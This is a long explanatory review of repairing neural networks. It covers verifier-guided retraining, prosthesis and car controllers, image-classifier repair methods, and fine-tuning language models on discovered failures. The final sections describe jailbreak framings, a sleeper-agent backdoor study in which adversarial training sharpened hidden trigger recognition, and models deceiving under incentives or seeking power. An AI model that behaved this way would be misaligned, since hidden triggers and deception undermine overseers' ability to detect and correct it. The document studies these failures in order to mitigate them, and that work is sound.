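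In the runaway example, at $\theta = 1$ with the counterexample $x = 2$, both ReLUs are off, and small changes in $\theta$ leave both outputs at zero. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent cannot remove the counterexample. Boetius and colleagues conclude that the example cannot be used to study termination for gradient-based methods, because the loop gets stuck inside a removal step.

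Similarly, a proof that the loop stops would not guarantee a repair if the method's removals fail. The termination theorem applies to the regression lines from the database index, because they are linear models with linear properties, but SpecRepair still missed some repairs that existed.

### What happened in practice

Since early-exit verifiers carry no guarantee, Boetius and colleagues tested whether this matters. They modified the verifier ERAN to either stop at the first counterexample or keep searching for the worst one, and ran the loop both ways with SpecRepair's method for removing counterexamples. The test cases were 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate $\varphi_2$ and 50 MNIST cases, in each of which a digit classifier had to become robust around 25 images at once. Each run had a three-hour limit. They counted two running times as equal if they differed by no more than 30 seconds.

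| | MNIST | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Any counterexample was faster | 86% | 97% |
| Worst counterexample was faster | 6% | 0% |
| Any counterexample took fewer rounds | 20% | 18% |
| Worst counterexample took fewer rounds | 56% | 79% |
| Repaired, using any counterexample | 100% | 100% |
| Repaired, using the worst counterexample | 96% | 82.5% |

Using the worst counterexample usually reduced the number of rounds, as the theory suggests. On ACAS Xu it did worse on this measure in 18% of cases, which matches the share in which it ran out of time, so it probably never needed more rounds when it finished. But finding the worst counterexample takes so much longer than finding an arbitrary one that using fewer rounds rarely made repair faster overall. The repaired networks were almost equally accurate with either method.

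Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop in any of their experiments. Some repairs failed because of timeouts or unsuccessful removals, but the number of rounds never became extremely high. On two sets of much smaller networks, a collision detector for simulated particles and the first stage of the database index, about one repair in ten failed with either kind of verifier. Judging by these runs, removal is the weaker of the two steps. All the networks were small, though, because verifiers have to be able to handle them in every round.

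Boetius and colleagues also tested the loop with a falsifier doing most of the searching, as in the original SpecRepair. The verifier often found counterexamples that the falsifier had missed, so the loop needed several more rounds. Ideally, the verifier would have run only once, to prove the network safe.

On MNIST, the falsifier that runs gradient descent on $f$ was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. Repair with this falsifier was the fastest option in 70% of the cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone. On ACAS Xu, where this falsifier is of little use, the experiments used SpecRepair's own falsifier. It was much faster than the verifier but sped up repair as a whole far less, because its counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds or to a network on which the final verifier runs took longer.

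### Finite sets and safety margins

Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the loop stops in practice with early-exit verifiers. Research on program synthesis uses almost the same loop and offers part of an explanation. A solver proposes a program that gives the right answer on all the test inputs so far, a checker looks for an input on which the program fails, and that input joins the tests. The loop must stop if there are finitely many possible inputs, because each round adds a new one, or finitely many candidate programs, because each round rules out at least the current one. Jha and Seshia (2014) point out in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that with infinitely many candidates it may or may not stop. They also show that using minimal counterexamples, chosen by a fixed ordering, does not widen the range of problems that the loop can solve. In the $\theta - x$ example,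 by contrast, whether the loop stops depends on choosing the worst counterexample.

A network on a computer has a finite number of possible inputs, but that limit is too large to be of practical use, since five 32-bit inputs have $2^{160}$ combinations, about $10^{48}$.

A safety margin can also force the loop to stop. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues required $f \ge 0.0001$ on the repair set, while the property only requires $f \ge 0$. Suppose that, for every network the loop produces, $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. After a successful removal, $f$ is at least 0.0001 at every old counterexample. It is below zero at a new counterexample, so the new one must be more than $0.0001/L$ away from all the old ones. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded input set, so the loop stops, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

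In the $\theta - x$ example, $L$ is 1, so each new counterexample exceeds the previous one by more than 0.0001, and the loop ends within about 10,000 rounds. In the $\sqrt 2$ example, the third removal with the same margin gives $\theta \approx 1.41418$, just below $\sqrt 2$, and the verifier then finds no counterexample.

This argument does not answer the question Boetius and colleagues left open, because their version of the loop has no margin and no limit on the weights. If the weights can grow from round to round, $L$ may grow with them. The argument also holds only if every removal succeeds with the margin included, which is harder than succeeding without it. With five inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$, its limit on the number of rounds is around $10^{20}$, so it cannot explain why the ACAS Xu repairs finished within three hours.

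## What repaired networks do on inputs they were not trained on

Many retrained networks never go through a verifier, because they are too large for one or because nobody has written down a formal property to check. Engineers learn how such a network behaves outside its repair set by running it on a held-out set, a collection of inputs that played no part in the repair. This can show whether the repair also fixed similar failures and whether it caused failures on inputs that the network used to handle correctly.

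Researchers call success on similar failures generalisation. New failures are easier to miss, because accuracy mixes them with the gains. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that the network got right before the repair, $r$ the share of its errors that the repair fixed, and $b$ the share of all inputs that went from right to wrong. The new accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,r - b.$$

If a network is right on 90% of inputs, and a repair fixes half of its errors but introduces errors on another 5% of inputs, its accuracy is still 90%. Drawdown measures only the net loss of accuracy, so it is zero here despite the new errors. The net loss can also be large. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's fine-tuned digit classifiers got its whole repair set right but lost 56 percentage points of accuracy on other inputs.

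### The prosthesis experiment

Majd and colleagues counted fixed failures and new failures separately for the network that controls the prosthetic ankle. They tested three constraints in separate experiments: the 10-degree limit on the ankle angle, the limit on how fast the angle may change (1.5 or 2 degrees per second), and the forbidden band from 1 to 3 degrees.

They compared their own exact solver, which changes the weights of one layer, with fine-tuning and retraining. The solver received 150 samples, some of which violated the constraint. Retraining used the whole original training set, which is much larger. Another 2,000 samples were held out for testing. The table gives averages over 50 runs. "Fixed" is the share of violating samples that the repair made safe, and "new" is the share of test samples that went from safe to unsafe.

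| Constraint | Fine-tuning: fixed / new | Retraining: fixed / new | Solver: fixed / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 degrees | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% | 99% / 0.09% |
| Limit on speed | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% | 98% / 0.19% |
| Forbidden band | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% | 93% / 0.11% |

Majd and colleagues do not state which samples the "fixed" percentages describe, but they are almost certainly the violating samples in the held-out set. All three methods ended up fixing every violating sample in the repair set, so all nine figures would be 100% if they described the repair set. Majd and colleagues also discuss the table as evidence about "unseen testing samples".

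On that reading, retraining matched the solver on two of the three constraints. Under the 10-degree limit, all three methods were within two percentage points, less than the variation between runs of fine-tuning. Under the speed limit, retraining and the solver both fixed 98% of the failures, while fine-tuning fixed ten percentage points fewer. Fine-tuning also caused about 49 new failures among the 2,000 test samples, compared with about 6 for retraining and 4 for the solver.

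The forbidden band is the constraint on which the methods differ. Retraining left about a quarter of the held-out violations, while the solver left 7%. This may be because counterexamples to this constraint are the hardest to label, and the solver does not need corrected labels. It can use whichever angle outside the band best fits the rest of the data. The experiment does not rule out other explanations, such as the difference in how many layers each method changes.

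On samples outside its guarantee, the solver left some violations in place and caused a few new ones, as the two training methods did. A method with a stronger guarantee can behave worse elsewhere. Majd and colleagues also tested REASSURE, which adds patch networks and whose guarantee covers whole regions around the repaired samples. Under the 10-degree limit, it fixed 97% of the violations and caused no new ones. Under the speed limit, it fixed 19% and made 85% of the test samples newly unsafe. They conclude that REASSURE cannot handle constraints like the speed limit, and they observed that its patches produced very large control values under the 10-degree limit too.

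In their shorter paper on the same prosthesis, Majd and colleagues alternated the solver with a verifier. For a set of violating samples, they measured the share that had no input within a given distance that violates a limit on the ankle angle. After one round of repair, the share was 100% for a distance of 0.5. For a distance of 1, it was 88% after the second round and reached 100% only after the third.

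In their final test, Majd and colleagues also tried one of the solver's networks on a changed gait. The healthy person whose walking had supplied the training data wore the device on a carbon-fibre frame fitted around the lower leg. The extra weight and off-centre position make people walk more slowly and less symmetrically, so their strides differ from those in the training data. During the ten-minute walk, the network stayed within its limits on angle and speed, even on inputs far from the repair set. The angle limits, −14 and 24 degrees, were looser than the 10 degrees used in the simulations. Majd and colleagues report no such walk for the fine-tuned or retrained networks.

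### Sixteen methods on image classifiers

The prosthesis network is tiny, and its violations have a simple remedy, such as a smaller angle. To compare sixteen repair methods, You and colleagues used larger networks with less uniform failures. Their five image classifiers ranged from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits, which was 97.9% accurate before repair, to the 249-layer ImageNet classifier, at 71.7%. The other three recognised faces (90.3%) and small photographs (86.2% and 65.5%). For each classifier, You and colleagues set aside between 1,976 and 25,000 images for repair and the same number for the final test, and ran every method three times.

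Four of the six methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network change the training data. One of them is guided mixing, described earlier. DeepRepair gives training images the visual style of the failures. HUDD sorts failing images into groups by what happens inside the network and retrains on images that resemble a typical member of each group. HybridRepair labels new images of kinds that are rare in the training set.

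The other two whole-network methods intervene more heavily. Apricot trains copies of the network on different subsets of the data, then moves the network's weights towards the copies that classify a failing image correctly and away from the copies that misclassify it. Editable Training changes the training objective so that later corrections do less damage.

Even these whole-network methods, the most effective group, fixed an average of only 14.8% of the errors on test images, far below the figures for the prosthesis. This may be because lowering the ankle angle fixes every violation of a 10-degree limit, while networks misclassify photographs for many unrelated reasons. Overall accuracy changed little. Relative to its original value, it rose by an average of 0.17% after whole-network repair, and fell by 0.50% after repair of selected layers and by 1.01% after repair of individual neurons.

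A network's accuracy can stay almost the same after a repair even when many of its predictions change. On the classifier that started at 65.5% accuracy, Editable Training fixed 36.5% of the errors, which amounts to 12.6% of all images, but about 12.4% of all images went from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore barely changed, although about a quarter of the images had gone from right to wrong or the reverse. You et al. point out that such changes matter to people who work with the system. A doctor who has learnt where a diagnostic model is reliable may go on trusting it in cases where the new version fails.

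At the other extreme, a method called GenMuNN caused no new errors, but it fixed nothing on four of the five classifiers. In general, the methods that changed a network most fixed the most errors and caused the most new ones. You et al. count 63 combinations of method and classifier that ran acceptably. Only 11 of these fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used whole-network methods.

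They also measured two properties that none of the repairs was designed to improve. One was resistance to attacks that use deliberately altered images. On the digit classifier, Apricot and Editable Training cut the success rate of these attacks by 70% or more. HUDD, one of the best methods for accuracy, made the classifiers easier to attack in every test. You et al. suspect that HUDD overfits to a small number of failing images.

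The other property was fairness, measured as the difference in the classifier's behaviour between two groups, such as people of different races in the face data. Most repairs changed this difference little. But one of the layer methods, 3M-DNN, increased it by 44% on the face classifier, while a neuron method called INNER reduced it by 34%. No method was among the best on every measure.

### Controllers that choose their own next input

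Unlike an image classifier, a controller affects its own next input, because its output moves the car or robot. Repairing one action can therefore lead the system into states it never used to visit, which a test set recorded with the old controller may not contain. Running the repaired controller in its environment is a better test, and a proof is stronger if it covers every path the system can take from its starting states.

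*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* compares fine-tuning with a new method, ReachECO, on this stronger standard. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Starting from the initial states, it computes at each time step a set certain to contain every state the system could have reached. If this set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action at the last step. If no action helps, the mistake was made earlier, so it tries the step before that, and so on. A solver then chooses an action for each affected cell, staying close to the original controller where it can, and the reachability analysis resumes. All other cells keep their original actions.

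The main test used a simulated car that must not hit the car in front. The researchers call the states from which a collision is unavoidable the losing set. The benchmark's brakes are very strong and can change the relative speed by 100 metres per second every second, so a car closing in at speed $v$ needs a gap of more than $v^2/200$ metres to avoid a collision, or 8 metres at 40 metres per second. The researchers trained five controllers by reinforcement learning. Before repair, each controller collided in between 12% and 33% of its simulated runs.

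The fine-tuning baseline also had a verifier in its loop. The verifier found states in which the controller's next action would lead into the losing set, and the researchers added these to the training data with full braking as the target. To protect existing behaviour, they also added 100,000 safe examples with the controller's original actions as targets. They fine-tuned, verified again, and repeated this until the verifier issued a certificate. One version of this loop used the same cell-based controllers as ReachECO, and another used ordinary ReLU networks. The table's last column gives the average change in the action, which ranges from −1 to 1 (full braking).

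| Method | Certificate | Seconds | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Losing set known* | | | | |
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, cell-based controllers | yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU networks | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| *Losing set unknown* | | | | |
| ReachECO, braking as the only alternative | yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
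| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, ReLU networks | no | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Both verified fine-tuning loops obtained a certificate, although nothing guaranteed in advance that they would. The task suited them because the losing set was known, which reduced a problem about long sequences of actions to one about single steps, and because full braking was a correct target for every failure.

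Fine-tuning changed the controllers' actions in many more states than ReachECO did, but the column for changed states counts any difference above one millionth, including changes too small for a passenger to notice. The average change is more informative. On the cell-based controllers, where the two methods can be compared directly, it was nine times as large with fine-tuning. The average change for the fine-tuned ReLU networks was the same as for ReachECO, but the two figures come from different kinds of controller, so they do not show that the methods change a controller equally little.

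The researchers also fine-tuned by reinforcement learning without the losing set, using a reward based on the smallest distance to the car in front. They did five runs and tested each at ten points during training. At every test point, some simulated drives that started close to the losing set ended in a collision, so the researchers did not attempt a certificate. ReachECO did obtain a certificate, but it was helped by having full braking as the only alternative action to try. With a general list of eleven actions, the search took too much computation for this set of starting states.

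ReachECO's repairs raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly, it seems, because collisions carry a heavy penalty. In a second task, docking a spacecraft, one of three controllers was unsafe in about a quarter of the runs that started in the region to be certified. ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

### New obstacles after deployment

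A controller can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, studied controllers that were safe until someone placed a new obstacle in their way. The original proof of safety was a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state $x$ that meets three conditions:

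- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- $B(x') \le \lambda B(x)$ whenever the controller takes the system from a safe state $x$ to the next state $x'$, for a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

If $B$ starts at or below zero, the third condition keeps it there at every step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle can break the second condition, because $B$ may be negative where the obstacle now stands. One response is global retraining, which learns a new controller and certificate for the whole state space.

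Lv and colleagues instead draw a box around the obstacle and leave the controller and the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate, which is a neural network, by solving a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the controller too. If that also fails, they retrain both inside the box. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

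They tested this on four control tasks, including the standard exercises of driving a weak car up a hill and balancing a pendulum, and added five obstacles one after another. Global retraining had two hours for each obstacle, but it succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks and ran out of time in every other case they report. Local repair succeeded for every obstacle in every task. The first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took under 90 seconds because each repair could reuse the previous repair's certificate.

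Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average in the cases where global retraining succeeded. There are only three such cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. In the third, the hill-climbing car, the first two stages of the repair failed, and retraining inside the box solved the problem. The pendulum's first obstacle also needed local retraining. So in these two tasks, gradient training produced a certified controller when it was limited to a small region. The size of the region also mattered in tests with the third obstacle on these tasks. Shrinking the margin around the obstacle to 60% of its usual size made the first two stages fail, and enlarging it to 140% made local retraining necessary again.

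After five obstacles, the locally repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since any safe controller has to steer around the obstacles. The certificates also assume exact knowledge of where each obstacle is and how each action moves the system.

### Protecting behaviour that was already correct

Adding old examples to the training data makes a network more likely to keep its correct behaviour, but does not guarantee that it will. Pengyuan Lu and colleagues designed an algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), that treats keeping this behaviour as a separate requirement. It is meant to repair controllers that succeed from some starting states and fail from others. ISAR tries random changes to the controller's parameters and tends to keep those that help with the failing starting states. A barrier term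 in its score gives an extremely large penalty to changes that risk causing failures from starting states where the controller already succeeds. A verifier then checks the result.

This addresses new failures directly but does not ensure that the search will find a repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* groups Lu and colleagues' work with methods that typically look at individual trajectories during the repair and use formal proof only afterwards. ReachECO and local certificate repair limit the damage differently, by leaving most of the controller unchanged.

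A simpler precaution is to keep the original network and combine its outputs with those of the repaired one. You et al. tried several ways of doing this with classifiers, such as averaging the two networks' confidence scores or using the answer with the higher score. In their example, the face classifier repaired by Apricot, this reduced new errors, unfairness and vulnerability to attack, while accuracy stayed fairly high. However, both networks have to run on every input, and You et al. add that the method reduces the side effects without explaining their cause.

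### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a repaired network passes all $n$ of its held-out tests. How often might it still fail? If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

For $p = 3/n$ this is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A network with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. If a network passes them all, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, and with 2,000 it is 0.15%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require three million tests in a row without a failure.

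This is evidence regardless of the training method, provided that the tests did not influence the repair.

The tests must also be independent. The prosthesis sensors take 100 readings a second, and each of the network's inputs covers ten consecutive readings. Neighbouring inputs are nearly identical, so 2,000 of them from one short walk would contain much less information than 2,000 from different days and different people. Ten minutes without a violation is closer to a few hundred repetitions of one person's stride than to tens of thousands of separate tests.

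Finally, the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and it limits how often failures occur without ruling them out. A third controller in the ReachECO experiments, which steers a simulated car around two obstacles, had no failures in 1,000 runs from random starting points. Its failure rate from such starting points is therefore probably below 0.3%. The verifier still found a possible collision after three time steps, and ReachECO had to change 39 cells before the controller could pass. Some of these cells lay in regions that the simulated runs almost never entered. The simulations cannot show whether the collision was rare but real or existed only in the verifier's cautious approximation.

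Aircraft using ACAS Xu could collide, but nearly all of Bak and Tran's batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained no collisions. Such a batch gives an upper bound of two collisions per million encounters, which is correct but does not rule collisions out. The true rate was about one in 20 million.

A low failure rate does not protect a network from an attacker, who can search for an input that makes it fail and then use that input every time. A network that fails once in 20 million inputs under normal conditions can then fail on every attempt. Retraining can even make a network easier to attack while improving its ordinary accuracy. HUDD's repaired classifiers were often more accurate on ordinary test images, but all of them were easier to fool.

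## Fine-tuning language models on discovered failures

For a language model, the repair set consists of prompts and answers. Testers look for prompts that lead to harmful answers, someone supplies a better answer to each, and developers fine-tune the model on these pairs. The steps are much the same as for the prosthesis or the image classifiers. But a language model usually samples its answers at random, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so it is hard to show that the model now behaves well even on the prompts it was trained on.

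### Prompts and preferred answers

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may comply when the request is framed as role-play or a hypothetical. Researchers call such prompts jailbreaks. According to *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the standard remedy is further fine-tuning on jailbreaks, either collected from human attacks or designed by researchers. The paper's method selects prompts by how often the model fails on them. It samples several answers to each candidate prompt, has three automatic judges label each answer, and scores the prompt's difficulty as the share of answers that at least two judges label harmful.

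The preferred answers can come from people, from a stronger model or from the same model under better conditions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using the last of these sources to repair deception. A small model names Australia's capital correctly when the question is neutral, but gives a wrong answer when the user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. The model's answer to the neutral question can then serve as the training target for the prompt with the offer.

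This solves the label problem easily, but a model trained this way may learn to ignore any text that accompanies a question, including a harmless request for a certain format. The fine-tuning data therefore also included pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, which it could not do by ignoring the statement. Further examples rewarded it for following format instructions.

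If the preferred answer to every jailbreak prompt in the training data is a refusal, a model can get every example right by refusing everything, much as a collision-avoidance network can satisfy $\varphi_2$ by giving the same scores for every input. *Self-Mined Hardness* guards against this by adding an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with an answer in which the model did not refuse.

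### No exact property to verify

For ACAS Xu, anyone can compute the satisfaction function from the five scores. But a person or a classifier has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful, and two competent judges may disagree. One could write a formal property such as "the classifier's harm score stays below 0.5", but a proof would cover only what the classifier can detect, and the classifier is also a network with counterexamples.

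A language model also has far more possible inputs than an ACAS Xu network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, compared with about $10^{48}$ possible inputs for an ACAS Xu network. No verifier checks for harmful outputs across all possible text, so only falsifiers are available, such as human testers and automated attacks.

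### A prompt in the training set can still fail

Once a prosthesis network gives a safe angle for a sensor reading, it gives the same angle every time. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. It draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Since $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite score, so is the product, and every answer that fits within the length limit can occur, however hard the training pushed against it. (Rounding can turn extremely small probabilities into zero. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens before drawing. That makes some answers impossible, but a harmful answer can consist entirely of tokens that survive the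 cut.)

Training lowers a probability very slowly once it is small. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one safe and one harmful, and the safe one scores $d$ higher. At $T = 1$, the harmful answer has probability $p = 1/(1+e^d)$. Fine-tuning on the safe answer minimises $-\ln(1-p)$, and the slope of this loss with respect to $d$ is $-p$. Each step of gradient descent therefore widens the gap by an amount proportional to $p$, which shrinks as training succeeds. With a step size of 1 and even odds at the start, it takes about 10,000 steps to bring $p$ down to 1 in 10,000 and about a million to reach 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000 the loss is already only 0.0001, and most people would have stopped training long before that.

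Preference training, which uses both the good and the bad answer, often penalises drift from the original model as well. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of that penalty, the best possible result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor can be tiny but is never zero, so even a perfect optimiser would leave the harmful answer possible.

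If a model fails on a prompt with probability 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test answers to that prompt will show no failure. In 100,000 answers after release, it will fail ten times on average. Checking the repair set therefore gives only statistical evidence, and the $3/n$ rule for held-out inputs also applies to each trained prompt.

Testing a model on one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear when it is sampled repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models that had already had safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share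 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The requests come from a public benchmark and were not chosen because the models had trained on them, so these figures don't measure how well fine-tuning fixes the examples it uses.

The classifier that judged the answers may have wrongly labeled some of them harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to flag about 63% of requests. But the classifier flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, the rate was at most about 2 in 100,000. Unless the classifier raises more false alarms on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, most of the 74% of requests it flagged for Llama must be real failures.

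Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that they have altered to give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully a fifth of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as under the original. In 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is $100/(2{,}000 \times 500)$, or 1 in 10,000. 500 samples from the original model would most likely include no harmful answers. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

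Each of these estimates applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasings can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testers may therefore find a prompt acceptable even though a close paraphrase of it is unacceptable.

### Success on the edited items themselves

Safety studies seldom report separate results for the prompts the model was fine-tuned on. Model-editing studies do report the equivalent for facts. Researchers change a language model's answer to a particular question, for example after an election, then test the model on that question, rephrasings of it and unrelated questions. Facts are a simpler case than harm because each question has one intended answer.

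*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its editor with several others, including two versions of fine-tuning. FT-L is the simpler version, and FT-EWC adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the model's earlier behaviour. The main score is the share of edited questions that the model answers as intended after all the edits. The table gives this score after one edit and after 1,000, on a set of factual questions called ZsRE. Each edit either succeeds or fails, so a fractional score for one edit is presumably an average over separate trials.

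| Model | FT-L | FT-EWC | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.43, then 0.17 | 0.97, then 0.57 | 0.93, then 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68, then 0.08 | 0.97, then 0.58 | 0.98, then 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.57, then 0.19 | 0.96, then 0.69 | 0.94, then 0.68 |

FT-L fails on more than half of single edits on the smallest model, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot fix one known item. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that FT-L trains only on the last token of the new answer, so if the answer is a date or a name of several tokens, the earlier ones get no training. In their tests on LLaMA-3-8B, FT-L got none of 1,000 edits right. FT-EWC shows that fine-tuning can handle a single edit, but it also changes many unrelated answers. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, only 15% of the answers to unrelated questions were unchanged after one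 edit, and only 2% after 1,000 edits.

The decline between one edit and 1,000 has a different cause. Editing studies usually train on one item until the model has learned it, then move to the next without revisiting earlier ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model this way on 1,000 edits, using another fine-tuning method called FT-M, and split the edits into five groups to track accuracy. By the end, the model answered 96% of the last group correctly but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When they instead trained the ordinary way, going through all 1,000 items repeatedly, every group ended at 97% or higher.

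| Model (FT-M, 1,000 ZsRE edits) | One item at a time | Repeated passes | Repeated passes, rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 77.6% |

A model that is fine-tuned properly gets almost all of its fine-tuning examples right. This agrees with the photograph experiment, in which plain fine-tuning fitted the whole repair set. In safety work, failures arrive over months, and a developer who patches each one as it comes in and discards the old examples risks undoing earlier patches. Keeping the whole collection and training on all of it avoids most of that.

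This success carries over poorly to rephrased questions. After repeated passes over CounterFact, a second set of edits, the Qwen model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly but only 35.4% of the rephrased ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) likewise found that when edits are made in sequence, current editing methods do worse at generalising than on the edited items themselves.

### New kinds of prompt

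Two studies show why success on known failures is weak evidence about unknown ones. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Human testers still found new failures afterwards, though each took roughly twice as long to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training on failures found without the trigger did not remove this behaviour, and it could teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, making the misbehaviour harder to detect.

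The largest recent test is Chen and colleagues' study. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks per failure but never the test questions. For a benchmark on which the untrained model scores $b$ and the trained model $s$, with 1 as a perfect score, the study measures

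$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b},$$

the share of the gap that the method closed. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of it and still fails a fifth of the time. "Mitigated" therefore means that the failure became less common. The agents optimised the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve, so a method could not win by fixing a single benchmark.

Every failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw or heard of. Six of the ten show the range:

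| Failure | Scored during the search | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | harmful requests disguised in three ways | an unfamiliar family of disguises and a different grader |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | hijacking and extraction attacks on text tasks | an agent that uses tools |
| Deception | false statements under pressure | a new set of incentives to deceive |
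| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | answers, feedback and personal disputes | repeated pushback over several turns |
| Power seeking | text adventure games and another benchmark | other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | three privacy benchmarks | questions on European data-protection law, from one of the three |

On all ten, the method that had scored best in the search beat the untrained model on the held-out test. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can generalize beyond its training examples, because nobody selected those methods by their held-out scores. But the held-out tests are fairly similar to the search benchmarks, since Chen and colleagues required each test to probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks it was paired with. They reasoned that a fix for one mechanism need not help with another. A model trained not to lie under pressure, for instance,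 may still lie when instructed to.

The researchers also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which another language model invents scenarios and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns. Models trained with the selected methods did better than untrained models on almost every failure, but the size of the gain varied. Petri scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. That closed about 28% of the gap to a perfect score, whereas the best deception method had closed 82% on the benchmarks used in the search. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives 85%, against 20% for ideas from human researchers, who could not revise them after seeing results.) A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audit as the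 top one. A method from the bottom, which had slightly improved every benchmark in the search, scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model.

### How much depends on the variety of failures

The same study directly tested training against a narrow set. A team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its gap. The resulting method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

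Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and tested 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that had not been used to score it. All the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests and appear to pose the same problem, but the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one benchmark rising and two falling.

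Together with the main results, this suggests that the variety of failures in the repair set matters more than how well the model performs on it. The comparison is imperfect because the single-benchmark prompt-injection result comes from one run. But fine-tuning on one source of failures would produce this pattern if it taught the model to recognise that source.

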